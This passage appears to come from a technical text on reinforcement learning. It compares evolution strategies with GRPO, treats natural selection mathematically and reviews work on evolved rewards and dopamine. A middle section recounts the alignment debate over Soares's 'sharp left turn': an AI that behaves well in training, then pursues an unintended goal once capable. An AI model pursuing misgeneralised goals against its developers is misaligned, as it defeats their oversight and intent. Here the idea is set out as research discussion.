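The runs used α = 0.00075, N = 30, about 4 billion weights and 100 updates per task. The formula predicts that ES moves the model about 87 after one task and 173 after four, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved it 1.0 after one task and 1.8 after four. Nearly all the movement under ES was therefore noise, but the two methods reached similar accuracy. Each perturbed copy is also about 95 from the weights it was sampled around, with σ = 0.0015.

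Drift that doesn't affect performance on the trained task may still harm performance on other tasks. As the model learned the four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Over three runs, average accuracy on Countdown, the first task, fell from 74.5% to 64.9% by the end of the sequence under ES, although the runs differed widely, and hardly changed under GRPO. With 300 updates per task instead of 100, the model trained with ES lost much more of what it had learned earlier.

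Abdi and colleagues saw forgetting during training on a single task. As ES trained a model on Countdown, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell to about 10% below its best. The decline continued after Countdown accuracy levelled off at about 200 updates. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO.

The random-walk formula suggests two remedies. Stopping at 200 updates instead of 500 would cut the distance by more than a third, and using four times as many copies would halve it but take four times the compute per update. However, distance alone does not determine forgetting. Hoy and colleagues moved a model step by step along each method's direction, and found that ES's direction behaved much like a random one. General abilities fell faster along GRPO's direction, and GRPO preserved them because it stopped so soon.

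Not every ability outside the training task suffered. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points under ES and lost 1.3 under GRPO. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) also found that an ability learned through ES carried over to new material. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. If the model said it knew, the reward was 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Otherwise, the reward was 1.

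Park and colleagues measured how well a model's yes or no separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. A 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The model had trained only on English trivia, but it also improved on other sets of questions, other languages and invented facts that the researchers had taught it beforehand. They attribute most of the gain to the small share of weights that changed the most. An experiment could keep only those changes, undo the others, and test whether forgotten abilities return.

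## Natural selection as a search on reproductive success

Evolution strategies take their basic idea from natural selection, in which random variants also compete and those that leave more offspring become more common. Natural selection doesn't store an estimate of how many more offspring an animal can expect from its present situation, so it looks like direct optimisation with reproductive success as the reward. AI safety researchers disagree about how close the similarity is. This matters because some of them treat human evolution as evidence of how trained AI systems will behave in new situations.

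### Soares's argument from evolution

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the case in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. His subject was the "sharp left turn", a stage that he expects in the development of AI. At that stage a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas, while the goals that its developers trained into it do not. Soares considers humans the one real example of intelligence being developed, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

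1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives to reproduce.
2. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about genetics, but in their surroundings these urges spread their genes well enough.
3. Humans then became far more capable in a short time. With machines, they now outperform other animals even in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry.
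4. Humans also became able to understand genetic fitness, but they did not start eating and having sex for its sake. They invented condoms.

An AI system might likewise behave well throughout training, then pursue an unintended goal once it is capable enough to have new options. This would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

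Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the leap in human ability chiefly to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned, and sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes his account of evolutionary history. The argument about goals depends less on this dispute than on what natural selection selects.

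### Kosoy's reply and Turner's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied under Soares's post that evolution is an imperfect analogy because it selects the policy directly. A model-based AI system, which learns how its environment works and plans accordingly, selects three things separately:

- The *world-model* predicts what will happen. It should generalise fairly well in principle, since a true description of the world is simple and reality exposes false ones. But a false model may go wrong in only a few special situations, where a single mistake can be very costly.
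- The *reward function* represents what the user wants. It generalises much less easily, because human preferences are complex and the data about them may contain systematic errors.
- The *plan* is a policy that the system works out from its world-model and reward function. It causes the least trouble, because the system can test it in the world-model on situations that never came up in training, as far as computing power allows.

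In the two-step task, state N looks like M, but action A loses 5 points there. A policy selected for its results in S and M will pick A in N. A planner whose world-model represents N correctly can predict the loss and pick B. But if its reward function is wrong about N, the planner will pursue the wrong outcome just as competently.

Kosoy concluded that this separation makes alignment generalise better, though not nearly well enough. In the comment, Kosoy proposed tackling the remaining problems with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical framework published with Alexander Appel in late 2021. Kosoy explained the framework in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

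Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that evolution never selected people's decisions. Genes specify a brain, probably including some reward circuitry and the broad form of its learning processes, and the brain then learns its own policy. Two people with the same genes can learn different policies if they are raised differently. A mutation that changes how fast a brain learns affects decisions only indirectly and statistically. Turner agreed that the analogy between genetic fitness and human values misleads people, but for other reasons.

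Kosoy answered that "policy" meant the entire behaviour, including the learning algorithm. This fits the formal definition, because a state can include everything that has happened so far. A bird that avoids any kind of berry that has made it ill behaves differently on its first day and its hundredth, but it follows the same rule for choosing actions based on its history. Genes can encode that rule without encoding what to do about any particular berry.

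In Kosoy's account, a genotype spreads according to its expected reward, meaning reproductive success, and the accuracy of the beliefs it produces matters only through its effect on that reward. A rabbit that flees from every rustle is usually wrong about the danger, but its genes spread if it leaves more offspring than a rabbit with better judgement. Selection also had to find genotypes that build learners, since nothing required genotypes to do so.

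In a footnote, Kosoy added that evolution is not even model-free reinforcement learning. Kosoy was using the term in its narrow sense, for systems that learn V or Q, and natural selection keeps no such estimates. Turner was also right about what the genes build. The two descriptions are compatible because Kosoy was describing the signal that changes gene frequencies, while Turner was describing what those genes do during an organism's life.

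### Selection as a gradient step

Population genetics lets us check how closely selection resembles gradient ascent on expected reward. Suppose organisms reproduce by copying themselves and come in two genotypes. Genotype A leaves 1.2 offspring on average and genotype B leaves 1.5. These averages are the genotypes' *fitnesses*. A population with 100 of each has a mean fitness of 1.35.

The next generation has 120 of A and 150 of B, so the frequency of B rises from 0.5 to 150/270 = 0.556. The new mean fitness is 0.444 × 1.2 + 0.556 × 1.5 = 1.367. In general, a genotype with frequency pᵢ and fitness wᵢ has the new frequency

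pᵢ′ = pᵢ wᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the mean fitness. The mean rose by 0.0167 here. Each genotype's fitness is 0.15 from the mean, so the variance in fitness is 0.15² = 0.0225, and 0.0225 / 1.35 is also 0.0167. This is no coincidence. When fitnesses are fixed and offspring are exact copies, the rise in mean fitness always equals the variance divided by the mean.

To compare this with a policy gradient, we can treat the population as a policy that picks B with probability p and A otherwise. The log-odds of B, h = ln(p / (1 − p)), corresponds to the difference between two softmax preferences. Selection multiplies the ratio of B to A by 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 each generation, so h rises by ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223.

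The ordinary gradient of ln w̄ with respect to h is

p(1 − p)(1.5 − 1.2) / w̄ = 0.25 × 0.3 / 1.35 = 0.056

which is only a quarter of the change that selection makes. But the natural gradient, which Kakade used in Tetris, divides this by F, and for a choice between two options F = p(1 − p) = 0.25. The result is 0.3 / 1.35 = 0.222, very close to 0.223.

The remaining difference comes from taking one large step along a curve, which makes the result of a natural-gradient step depend slightly on the parameter used to describe the policy. With p as the parameter instead of h, the step is 0.25 × 0.3 / 1.35 = 0.0556, exactly the amount by which selection raised the frequency of B.

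The two gradients differ most when B is rare. At a frequency of 1%, the ordinary gradient is about 0.0025 and the natural gradient is 0.249, while selection still raises h by 0.223. A better genotype therefore increases relative to its rival at the same rate whether it is rare or common.

In this simple case, selection performs natural-gradient ascent on the logarithm of mean fitness. The numbers of offspring change the frequencies by the right amounts without any organism calculating a gradient. The example supports Kosoy's description of the signal, but it assumes fixed fitnesses, exact copying and a population large enough for chance effects to average out.

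### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

A more general formula separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes between generations. Let z be any measurable trait, such as wing length, and let Δzᵢ be the average difference between the offspring of genotype i and their parents. The average trait in the next generation is Σ pᵢ wᵢ (zᵢ + Δzᵢ) / w̄. Subtracting the old average gives the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970:

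Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers any tendency of offspring to differ from their parents.

Suppose A's wings are 10 mm long and B's are 12 mm. The covariance is 0.15, because B is 0.15 above the mean in fitness and 1 mm above it in wing length, and A is below by the same amounts. Selection therefore lengthens the average wing by 0.15 / 1.35 = 0.11 mm. If poor food also leaves every offspring's wings 0.2 mm shorter than its parent's, the second term is −0.2 and the average falls by 0.09 mm, even though selection favours long wings.

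The policy gradient for a single decision has the same form as the first term. It is the average of the return times ∇ log π, which equals their covariance because ∇ log π averages zero. ES resembles selection even more closely. If a trait is normally distributed with variance σ² and offspring inherit it exactly, the first term equals σ² times the slope of ln w̄ with respect to the trait's mean. ES moves the mean of a normal distribution to raise its average score in much the same way, but a programmer chooses the distribution's width and the step size, while in a natural population the existing variation sets both.

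When z is fitness, the first term becomes the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, which was 0.0167 in the earlier example. A variance cannot be negative, so selection on its own can only raise mean fitness or leave it unchanged. This is a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

In sexual species, each parent passes on half of its genes, so a good combination of genes often breaks up before it reaches the offspring. The theorem therefore uses only the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance due to genes whose effects add up.

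In his essay *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala quotes the biologists Douglas Futuyma and Mark Kirkpatrick, whose textbook treats the theorem with caution. They explain that selection alone would raise mean fitness by a few per cent per generation, but other forces continually cancel these gains. Chance affects the first term of the Price equation, while harmful mutations, recombination and environmental changes affect the second.

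### Luck, sex and changing environments

The figures 1.2 and 1.5 are expected numbers of offspring, and actual numbers vary. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it has children, and the other goes on to have some, the two still had the same fitness in this sense. Expected and actual offspring differ in the same way as an expected return and the return from one episode. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring would be true by definition.

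*Genetic drift* is the effect of such luck on gene frequencies. Suppose the population starts with billions of each genotype instead of 100, and only 100 of their offspring survive, chosen at random. B's frequency will still average 0.556, but with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and it will fall below half about 11% of the time. If the fitnesses were 1.00 and 1.01, selection would raise B's frequency by only 0.0025, and the standard deviation would be 20 times larger than that. With a million survivors, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.0005. Sampling noise can outweigh selection in a small population, just as it can outweigh the gradient in a small batch in policy-gradient training.

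New mutations are especially exposed to drift, because each starts as a single copy. In a large, stable population, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of becoming established.

Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can lower mean fitness even when chance plays no part. For example, an organism might have two genes, each with an upper-case and a lower-case version, where the matched combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 2 and the mismatched Ab and aB have a fitness of 1. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 2, and selection doesn't change it because all its members are equally fit. With random mating, half of the couples consist of an AB and an ab. If the two genes are inherited independently, half of those couples' offspring are mismatched, which is a quarter of all offspring. Mean fitness then falls to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25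 × 1 = 1.75.

Environments change too, as the peppered moth shows. In England, pale moths once far outnumbered dark ones because birds found them hard to see. When factory soot blackened their surroundings, dark moths became better hidden and more common. The pale ones recovered after pollution fell. In Sotala's illustration, 1% of a pale moth's 300 offspring survive to breed, for a fitness of 3, while a gene for dark colour raises survival to 1.33% and fitness to 4. If the two forms start in equal numbers, 88% of the population is dark after seven generations.

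A change in pollution can reverse this advantage. Mean fitness then drops because the population now has the wrong colour, and selection starts to raise it again by favouring the colour it previously removed. Because the slope that selection follows keeps changing, mean fitness need not end up higher than it began.

### Selection that lowers mean fitness

An organism's environment includes the other members of its species, so selection can change the fitnesses it acts on. Biologists call this *frequency dependence*, and it can make mean fitness fall in every generation.

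The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in the study of cooperation, is a simple example. Unrelated animals meet in random pairs, and each inherits a tendency to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator has none and the defector has 5. If x is the frequency of cooperators, a cooperator's fitness is 3x, a defector's is 1 + 4x, and the population's mean fitness is 1 + 3x − x².

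| Generation | Cooperators | Fitness of cooperators | Fitness of defectors | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Defectors always have more offspring than cooperators in the same population, so they take over. Everyone then has about a third as many offspring as cooperators had when they were common.

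The Price equation still holds. In the first generation, the variance in fitness is 0.325, so the first term is 0.325 / 2.89 = +0.112, which is how much mean fitness would rise if each type kept its old fitness. But the additional defectors lower the fitness of both types, which makes the second term −0.187, so mean fitness falls by about 0.075.

Selection here resembles the semi-gradient in Q-learning, which treats its target as a constant even though the target depends on the parameters. At x = 0.9, with each type's fitness held at its current value, mean fitness rises by 1.9 per unit of frequency that moves from cooperation to defection. When the effect of that move on everyone's fitness is included, mean fitness instead rises with cooperation, at a rate of 3 − 2x, which is 1.2 here. Following the true gradient of mean fitness would therefore increase cooperation, but selection eliminates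 it.

Sotala retells a similar example from Futuyma and Kirkpatrick, about plants. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Trunks spread until the whole population consists of trees that shade one another. Each tree then puts so much energy into its trunk that it produces fewer fruits than each bush did.

In another of their examples, selection cycles. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote kill their competitors. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make just the antidote take over. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither take over. That population is vulnerable to the toxin, and the cycle starts again. No fixed function of the population's make-up could rise at every stage of the cycle, because the population returns to where it began.

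### What organisms are selected to maximise

Some biologists still describe natural selection as maximising something. Iritani and West, in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution*, argue that inclusive fitness is the most general answer to what organisms are selected to maximise. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't refute this claim, because it concerns a population's average fitness, whereas the claim concerns how individual organisms appear designed.

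Fisher showed that selection should produce organisms that appear designed to maximise their fitness. According to Iritani and West, fitness equals an individual's lifetime number of offspring in the special case where there are no social interactions, all offspring are equal and the population stays roughly constant. Counting an individual's own offspring cannot explain why sterile worker ants help their relatives to breed. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton solved this problem by including in fitness an organism's effects on relatives who share its genes.

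In the simplest version, helping is favoured when

r b > c

where c is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, b is the number that the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. Giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more changes inclusive fitness by −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5, so genes for such help can spread. The same sacrifice for a cousin changes it by −1 + ⅛ × 3 = −0.625.

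Iritani and West give two reasons for treating inclusive fitness as the quantity that selection maximises. Selection favours genes that increase it, and it depends only on the organism's own traits, so an organism could in principle maximise it. Mean fitness fails the second condition because it also depends on what other organisms do. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the animals are unrelated (r = 0), an animal in the first generation can expect 4.6 offspring if it defects and 2.7 if it cooperates. Each animal does as well as it can against the others, and mean fitness falls as a result.

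Soares's argument requires selection to favour organisms whose traits spread their genes, but it doesn't require mean fitness to rise. It can therefore hold even when Fisher's theorem fails.

### Whether fitness is a target or a measurement

Sotala accepts the mathematics but denies that evolution optimises for fitness in the way that developers optimise a program to classify pictures. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for pale colour. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the colour genes are the pale version, and breeds all of the palest moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. In the next generation, 67.5% of the genes are the pale version. Each pale gene left 45 copies on average and each dark gene 32.5, so the pale version had the higher fitness. But the breeder was selecting for pale moths, and fitness only measures how strong that selection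 was.

The same equations apply when birds do the selecting. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for particular traits, and that the traits it selects for keep changing. A picture classifier, by contrast, is trained on the same criterion throughout. If evolutionary history is any guide, he argues, an AI trained consistently towards one goal should keep it more reliably than humans kept theirs.

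Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the essay that the traits are not arbitrary. A breeder first decides that pale moths are desirable and then arranges for them to have more offspring. In nature the environment comes first, and it determines which colour helps a moth survive and reproduce. Someone who knows this can predict that the favoured colour will change when soot arrives, while someone who knows only that evolution has been selecting pale moths will expect more pale moths.

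Sotala's reasoning would also apply to REINFORCE, where the return is only the number that determines how strongly an action is reinforced. Developers still describe REINFORCE as optimising expected reward, because they choose the reward before training and small steps along the exact gradient raise its average. Evolution has no reward chosen in advance, but the expected number of surviving offspring in a given environment is well defined before anyone counts them. The better reason to doubt that fitness is a target comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where selection can lower the average of the quantity that drives it.

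Changing criteria do not set evolution apart from reinforcement learning either. Gao pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, might learn a tactic that beats weak networks, then stop gaining from it once its opponents learn to defend against it. The hill-climbing backgammon players also faced a new opponent whenever the champion changed. Sotala answered that AlphaGo always gains from winning, whereas bacteria are first selected to make a toxin and then to stop making it. But making the toxin is like using a tactic in Go, and leaving descendants is like winning, so the two cases are more similar than he suggests.

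### Whether humans count as a failure

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a success by evolution's standard. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape when success is measured by the number of copies of a species' genes. In his view, a real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and the archaeological record contains no ruins from such a species. He concedes that people could not have observed such a failure in their own ancestors.

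Critics answered that selection within a species increases a gene's share of the population, which may have little to do with its total number of copies. A commenter called TekhneMakre described two imaginary genes. Gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but every copy of it slightly reduces everyone's number of offspring. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A spreads through the whole species, even if the species dies out as a result, and gene B disappears. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it shows that a population's size is a poor measure of what selection favoured within it.

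Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, and that a gene as harmful as A can eventually eliminate the species that carries it. TekhneMakre accepted that this happens but thought it much weaker than selection within a species. On that view, the growth of the human population is weak evidence of whether individuals pursue what selection favoured. Most people who know that donating sperm or eggs would spread their genes never do it, and many who could afford large families choose small ones.

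Others in the discussion argued that evolution will correct this, because the descendants of people who want many children will gradually replace everyone else. That may be true over many generations, but it doesn't help the first generation to face the new conditions, because an outer search can remove a bad policy only after it has been used.

Sotala also questions whether people's goals changed at all. The desire for sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, so selection also favoured wanting children and wanting to care for them. People limited their families long before modern contraception, and some foraging societies did so through infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. In a 2022 survey, 78% of respondents had or wanted children. Sotala concludes that humans still want what selection made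 them want, and that circumstances have changed the balance among these desires.

Gao agrees that the old drives persist and sees this as the problem. The drives spread because they led to surviving children under ancestral conditions, but they now lead to fewer. Sotala accepts this weaker version of the argument, that behaviour continues after its consequences have changed. He rejects the stronger version, that humans now do things entirely unconnected with what selection favoured. He had understood the posts he read to be making the stronger argument, and he expects that some other readers did too.

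Gao and Sotala later debated how different the behaviour has to be. Gao argued from the eradication of smallpox that old and rather abstract drives, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, can suddenly produce unprecedented actions. Sotala replied that people in any earlier age would have understood the wish to end a disease, and that humans would be fairly happy with an AI that carried its goals into new situations as recognisably.

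An AI's developers correspond to the selection process, which favoured surviving offspring, rather than to our ancestors, who would recognise modern desires because they had the same ones. Sotala's comparison would reassure the developers if training could select for caring about people in itself, as he thinks evolution selected parents for caring about children. But parental care, like the desire for sex, spread only because it increased the number of surviving children. Selection depended on the effects of behaviour, whatever the motive, so any other motive with the same effects in the ancestral environment would have spread equally well.

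## Learning within a lifetime: what an outer search builds

Natural selection has produced animals that appear to estimate future reward, although it keeps no such estimates itself. It could do this because two processes run at different speeds. An outer search tries out genomes over many generations and keeps those that leave descendants. Each genome builds an inner learner, which changes its own behaviour within one lifetime. The number of surviving descendants is known far too late for the inner learner to learn from it, so the genome has to supply some other signal.

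### An inborn evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees for shelter. Each creature in it had two small neural networks:

- The action network chose where to move. A creature inherited its starting weights, and learning then changed them.
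- The evaluation network turned whatever the creature sensed into one number for how good its situation was. A creature inherited these weights too, but they stayed fixed for life.

The reward for a move was the change in the evaluation E:

rₜ = E(sₜ) − E(sₜ₋₁)

A rise in the evaluation made a creature more likely to repeat its last action in similar situations, and a fall made it less likely. Creatures that found enough food reproduced and the others died out, so nobody had to define a fitness score.

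Suppose a creature's input for plants to the north is 0.5 when the nearest is four squares away and 0.67 when it is three squares away. With an inherited weight of +2 on that input, a step towards the plant raises the weighted sum by about 0.33, so the creature learns to approach food. With a weight of −2, it learns just as readily to avoid food and probably starves. The creature can't learn to correct the weight, because it judges its actions only by this evaluation, but selection can correct it by removing that creature's line. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that a system for judging actions must therefore evolve along with the behaviour it judges.

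The evaluation network acts as a value function. When there is no other reward and γ = 1, the TD error is V(s′) − V(s), the same signal the creatures learned from. But during their lifetimes they used it only to change their policies, never to correct the evaluation, which evolution had set.

Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together produced surviving populations more often than either did alone. They also ran one successful population far past the original time limit and saw two effects over millions of steps. Through the *Baldwin effect*, behaviour that creatures first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became inborn. Through *shielding*, the inborn actions became good enough that a bad evaluation network did little harm, so selection stopped removing such networks. If the surroundings then changed, the population could be in trouble, because its members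 would start to learn from evaluation networks that had long been under little selection.

The original paper gave few settings and no statistics. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping each run when every creature had died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested creatures that used short lists of soft if-then rules instead of networks. The table shows how many steps the populations lasted on average.

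| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither | 905 | not tested |

Combining evolution and learning did best again, but most of the benefit came from learning. Neural creatures that evolved without learning died out sooner than creatures that wandered at random, which lasted 864 steps. This is weak evidence about evolution over long periods, because selection has hardly any time to work in 2,000 steps. Rule lists that only learned also outlasted neural networks that both learned and evolved, so the form of the policy mattered more than adding evolution.

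### Rewards that serve fitness without matching it

Ackley and Littman's creatures inherited something close to finished values. Animals more plausibly inherit rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness and the unpleasantness of pain, and learn from experience what predicts them. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards an outer search ought to install. They define the optimal reward function for a given learner as

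r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the whole life history of a learner that uses r in an environment drawn at random, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The outer search needs only F, one score per life, but the inner learner in their experiments used Q-learning, so it learned value estimates.

The first experiment took place on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between lives but not within one. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and a meal removed hunger for a single step. Water gave no fitness at all, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and this one led to the highest fitness:

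| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

It rewards agents for drinking. A hungry agent loses 0.04 less per step when it isn't thirsty, and a drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps on average, so drinking is worth roughly 0.4, compared with 0.5 or 1 for a step without hunger. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, though, agents spent so much time near the water that they ate too seldom.

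Given enough experience, Q-learning could have learned from food rewards alone that water leads to meals. But that information has to pass back from the food to the water one step at a time, as it did in the two-step task, and every new agent has to learn it again. The thirst penalty provides the knowledge that holds in every environment, while the agent's Q-values capture details specific to its own, such as which corner has the water. A reward that differs from fitness is useful here because the learner has limited time, and an ideal learner would need it less.

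In the second experiment the food was inside two boxes. An opened box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat, and then the food escaped. In one version the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave −0.05 for most hungry steps but only −0.01 when a box was half-open, so agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which a psychologist would probably have called play. When food appeared, they immediately gathered it at nearly full speed, while agents rewarded only according to fitness still had to learn how.

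Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a coarse list. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, instead worked backwards through an agent's life to calculate how fitness would change with each reward, then adjusted the rewards to increase fitness. On the food-and-water task, this came close to the result of the exhaustive search in minutes. They also tried using the optimal value function itself as the reward, which worked worse than random negative rewards because the agents looped through highly valued states and didn't go to the goal. If a state beside the goal has a value of 0.9, an agent that collects the value on every visit does well by staying nearby. Rewarding the change in value, in addition to the fitness reward, removed the problem, because an agent that steps forward and then back loses roughly what it gained. Ackley and Littman's creatures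 also learned from changes in value.

In nature, no program scores each lifetime, so *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) let rewards evolve through simulated births and deaths. Evolution stopped when food was too plentiful, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. Both results make sense if selection stabilises a reward only to the extent that it affects survival.

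### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known evidence that brains learn values comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release in bursts. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice after a signal. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the recordings looked like TD errors.

Suppose that juice is worth 1 and that the monkey cannot tell when the next signal will come, so the value of waiting is about 0. TD learning with little discounting then predicts these errors:

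| | At the signal | When juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice comes | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| After learning, juice comes | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The neurons followed this pattern. At first they fired when the juice arrived, and later they fired at the signal instead. When expected juice did not arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. A neuron that simply responded to pleasant things would have kept responding to the juice.

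Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013, using an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that one signal predicts sugar water, it learns little about a second signal added to the first, because the sugar is expected and the error is near zero. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal.

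These experiments support a learned prediction, but they don't settle how an animal chooses. As in an actor-critic system, a dopamine burst could adjust stored values, a separate policy, or both.

### Values or policies in the brain

Several researchers have proposed that animals learn policies directly. Policy-gradient models can account for most of the behaviour that scientists had explained with action values, and they don't require the brain to put every option on one numerical scale. It is also often easier to find out which action is better than to find out how much better it is, as the Tetris players showed.

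Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw tested the two accounts with brain scans in 2011. People chose repeatedly between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Suppose someone expects 0.5 from each option and both pay 1. If they learn a value for each option, both errors are +0.5 and both values should rise. If they learn only a preference between the options, nothing should change, because both paid the same. Activity in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, matched the training signal for a preference. It rose with the reward people obtained, fell with the reward they had missed, and did not depend on what they had expected.

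Other work weakened the evidence for values. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum whose firing followed the value of a particular action. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein showed in 2018 that the usual tests can find such neurons where there are none. Firing rates and learned values both drift slowly during an experiment, and unrelated quantities that drift slowly often seem correlated. When they applied a stricter test to neurons that earlier work had identified, they detected no action values. This doesn't prove that the brain lacks them, so the question remains open.

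In a 2023 paper, Luke Coddington and colleagues studied mice learning that a tone preceded a drop of water. The strength of a mouse's first dopamine responses to the water was related to how its behaviour later developed, but not to how its dopamine response to the tone developed, where a learned value should have appeared. Changing the dopamine signals had effects that fitted a model in which dopamine sets how fast a policy changes rather than supplying the error.

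Fox and Loewenstein, who argue that REINFORCE still estimates value, accept much of this criticism but doubt that policy gradients answer it. They add that a TD learner can update after every step and forget what happened, while a REINFORCE learner has to store the episode until it knows the return. A policy-gradient model may have fewer parameters for a scientist to fit, but it requires the animal to remember more. Some versions avoid storing the episode by keeping a fading trace of recent states and actions. Fox and Loewenstein reply that one can calculate values from such a trace, so it still contains that information.

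They would rather examine the assumptions behind both models. Value in the standard sense exists only if, among other things, the animal discounts the future exponentially and is indifferent to risk, and experiments have challenged both assumptions. They also want experimenters to test whether animals bootstrap or wait for full returns, and to use tasks with several steps. The lack of such steps is a weakness in Li and Daw's study. Each choice was a complete episode, so reward and return were the same, and the scans could not show how the brain credits an action whose reward comes much later.

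An actor-critic model perhaps fits the evidence as a whole best. Schultz's recordings are hard to explain without some learned prediction, because a plain REINFORCE learner has no quantity that should rise at a cue before any reward arrives. The studies of choice suggest that this prediction may help to train a policy instead of selecting actions itself. Li and Daw's signal is hard to explain on this account too, because a critic's errors should depend on what people expected.

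### An outer search without TD errors

An outer search can find learners that don't use TD errors. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved the learning rule as runnable code and kept the design of the policy network fixed. They barred actor-critic structure, TD errors and bootstrapped value targets to see whether the search would find something new.

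A language model produced the variants by either rewriting one component of a rule or combining two rules that worked well and had different code. Each new rule trained policies from scratch on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, five times per task. Its fitness was the average of its policies' best scores, rescaled so that 0 and 1 marked reference scores for each task. If its fitness was at least the population's current average, it replaced the weakest rule in the population.

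Each generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. After ten generations, the best rules had fitnesses of 0.65 to 0.69 when GPT-5.2 wrote the variants and 0.37 to 0.47 when Claude 4.5 Opus did. After the researchers tuned the constants in the best rules, the rules performed competitively with established algorithms, including PPO and the value-based method DQN.

So TD errors are not necessary for competent learning on tasks of this size. The experiment can't show whether evolution would have favoured them, because they were excluded from the search. Unlike natural selection, the search also didn't start from scratch, since both language models had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning. And because fitness was based on the best score at any point in training, a rule was not penalised for learning a good policy and then ruining it.

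### Selecting networks for how well they learn

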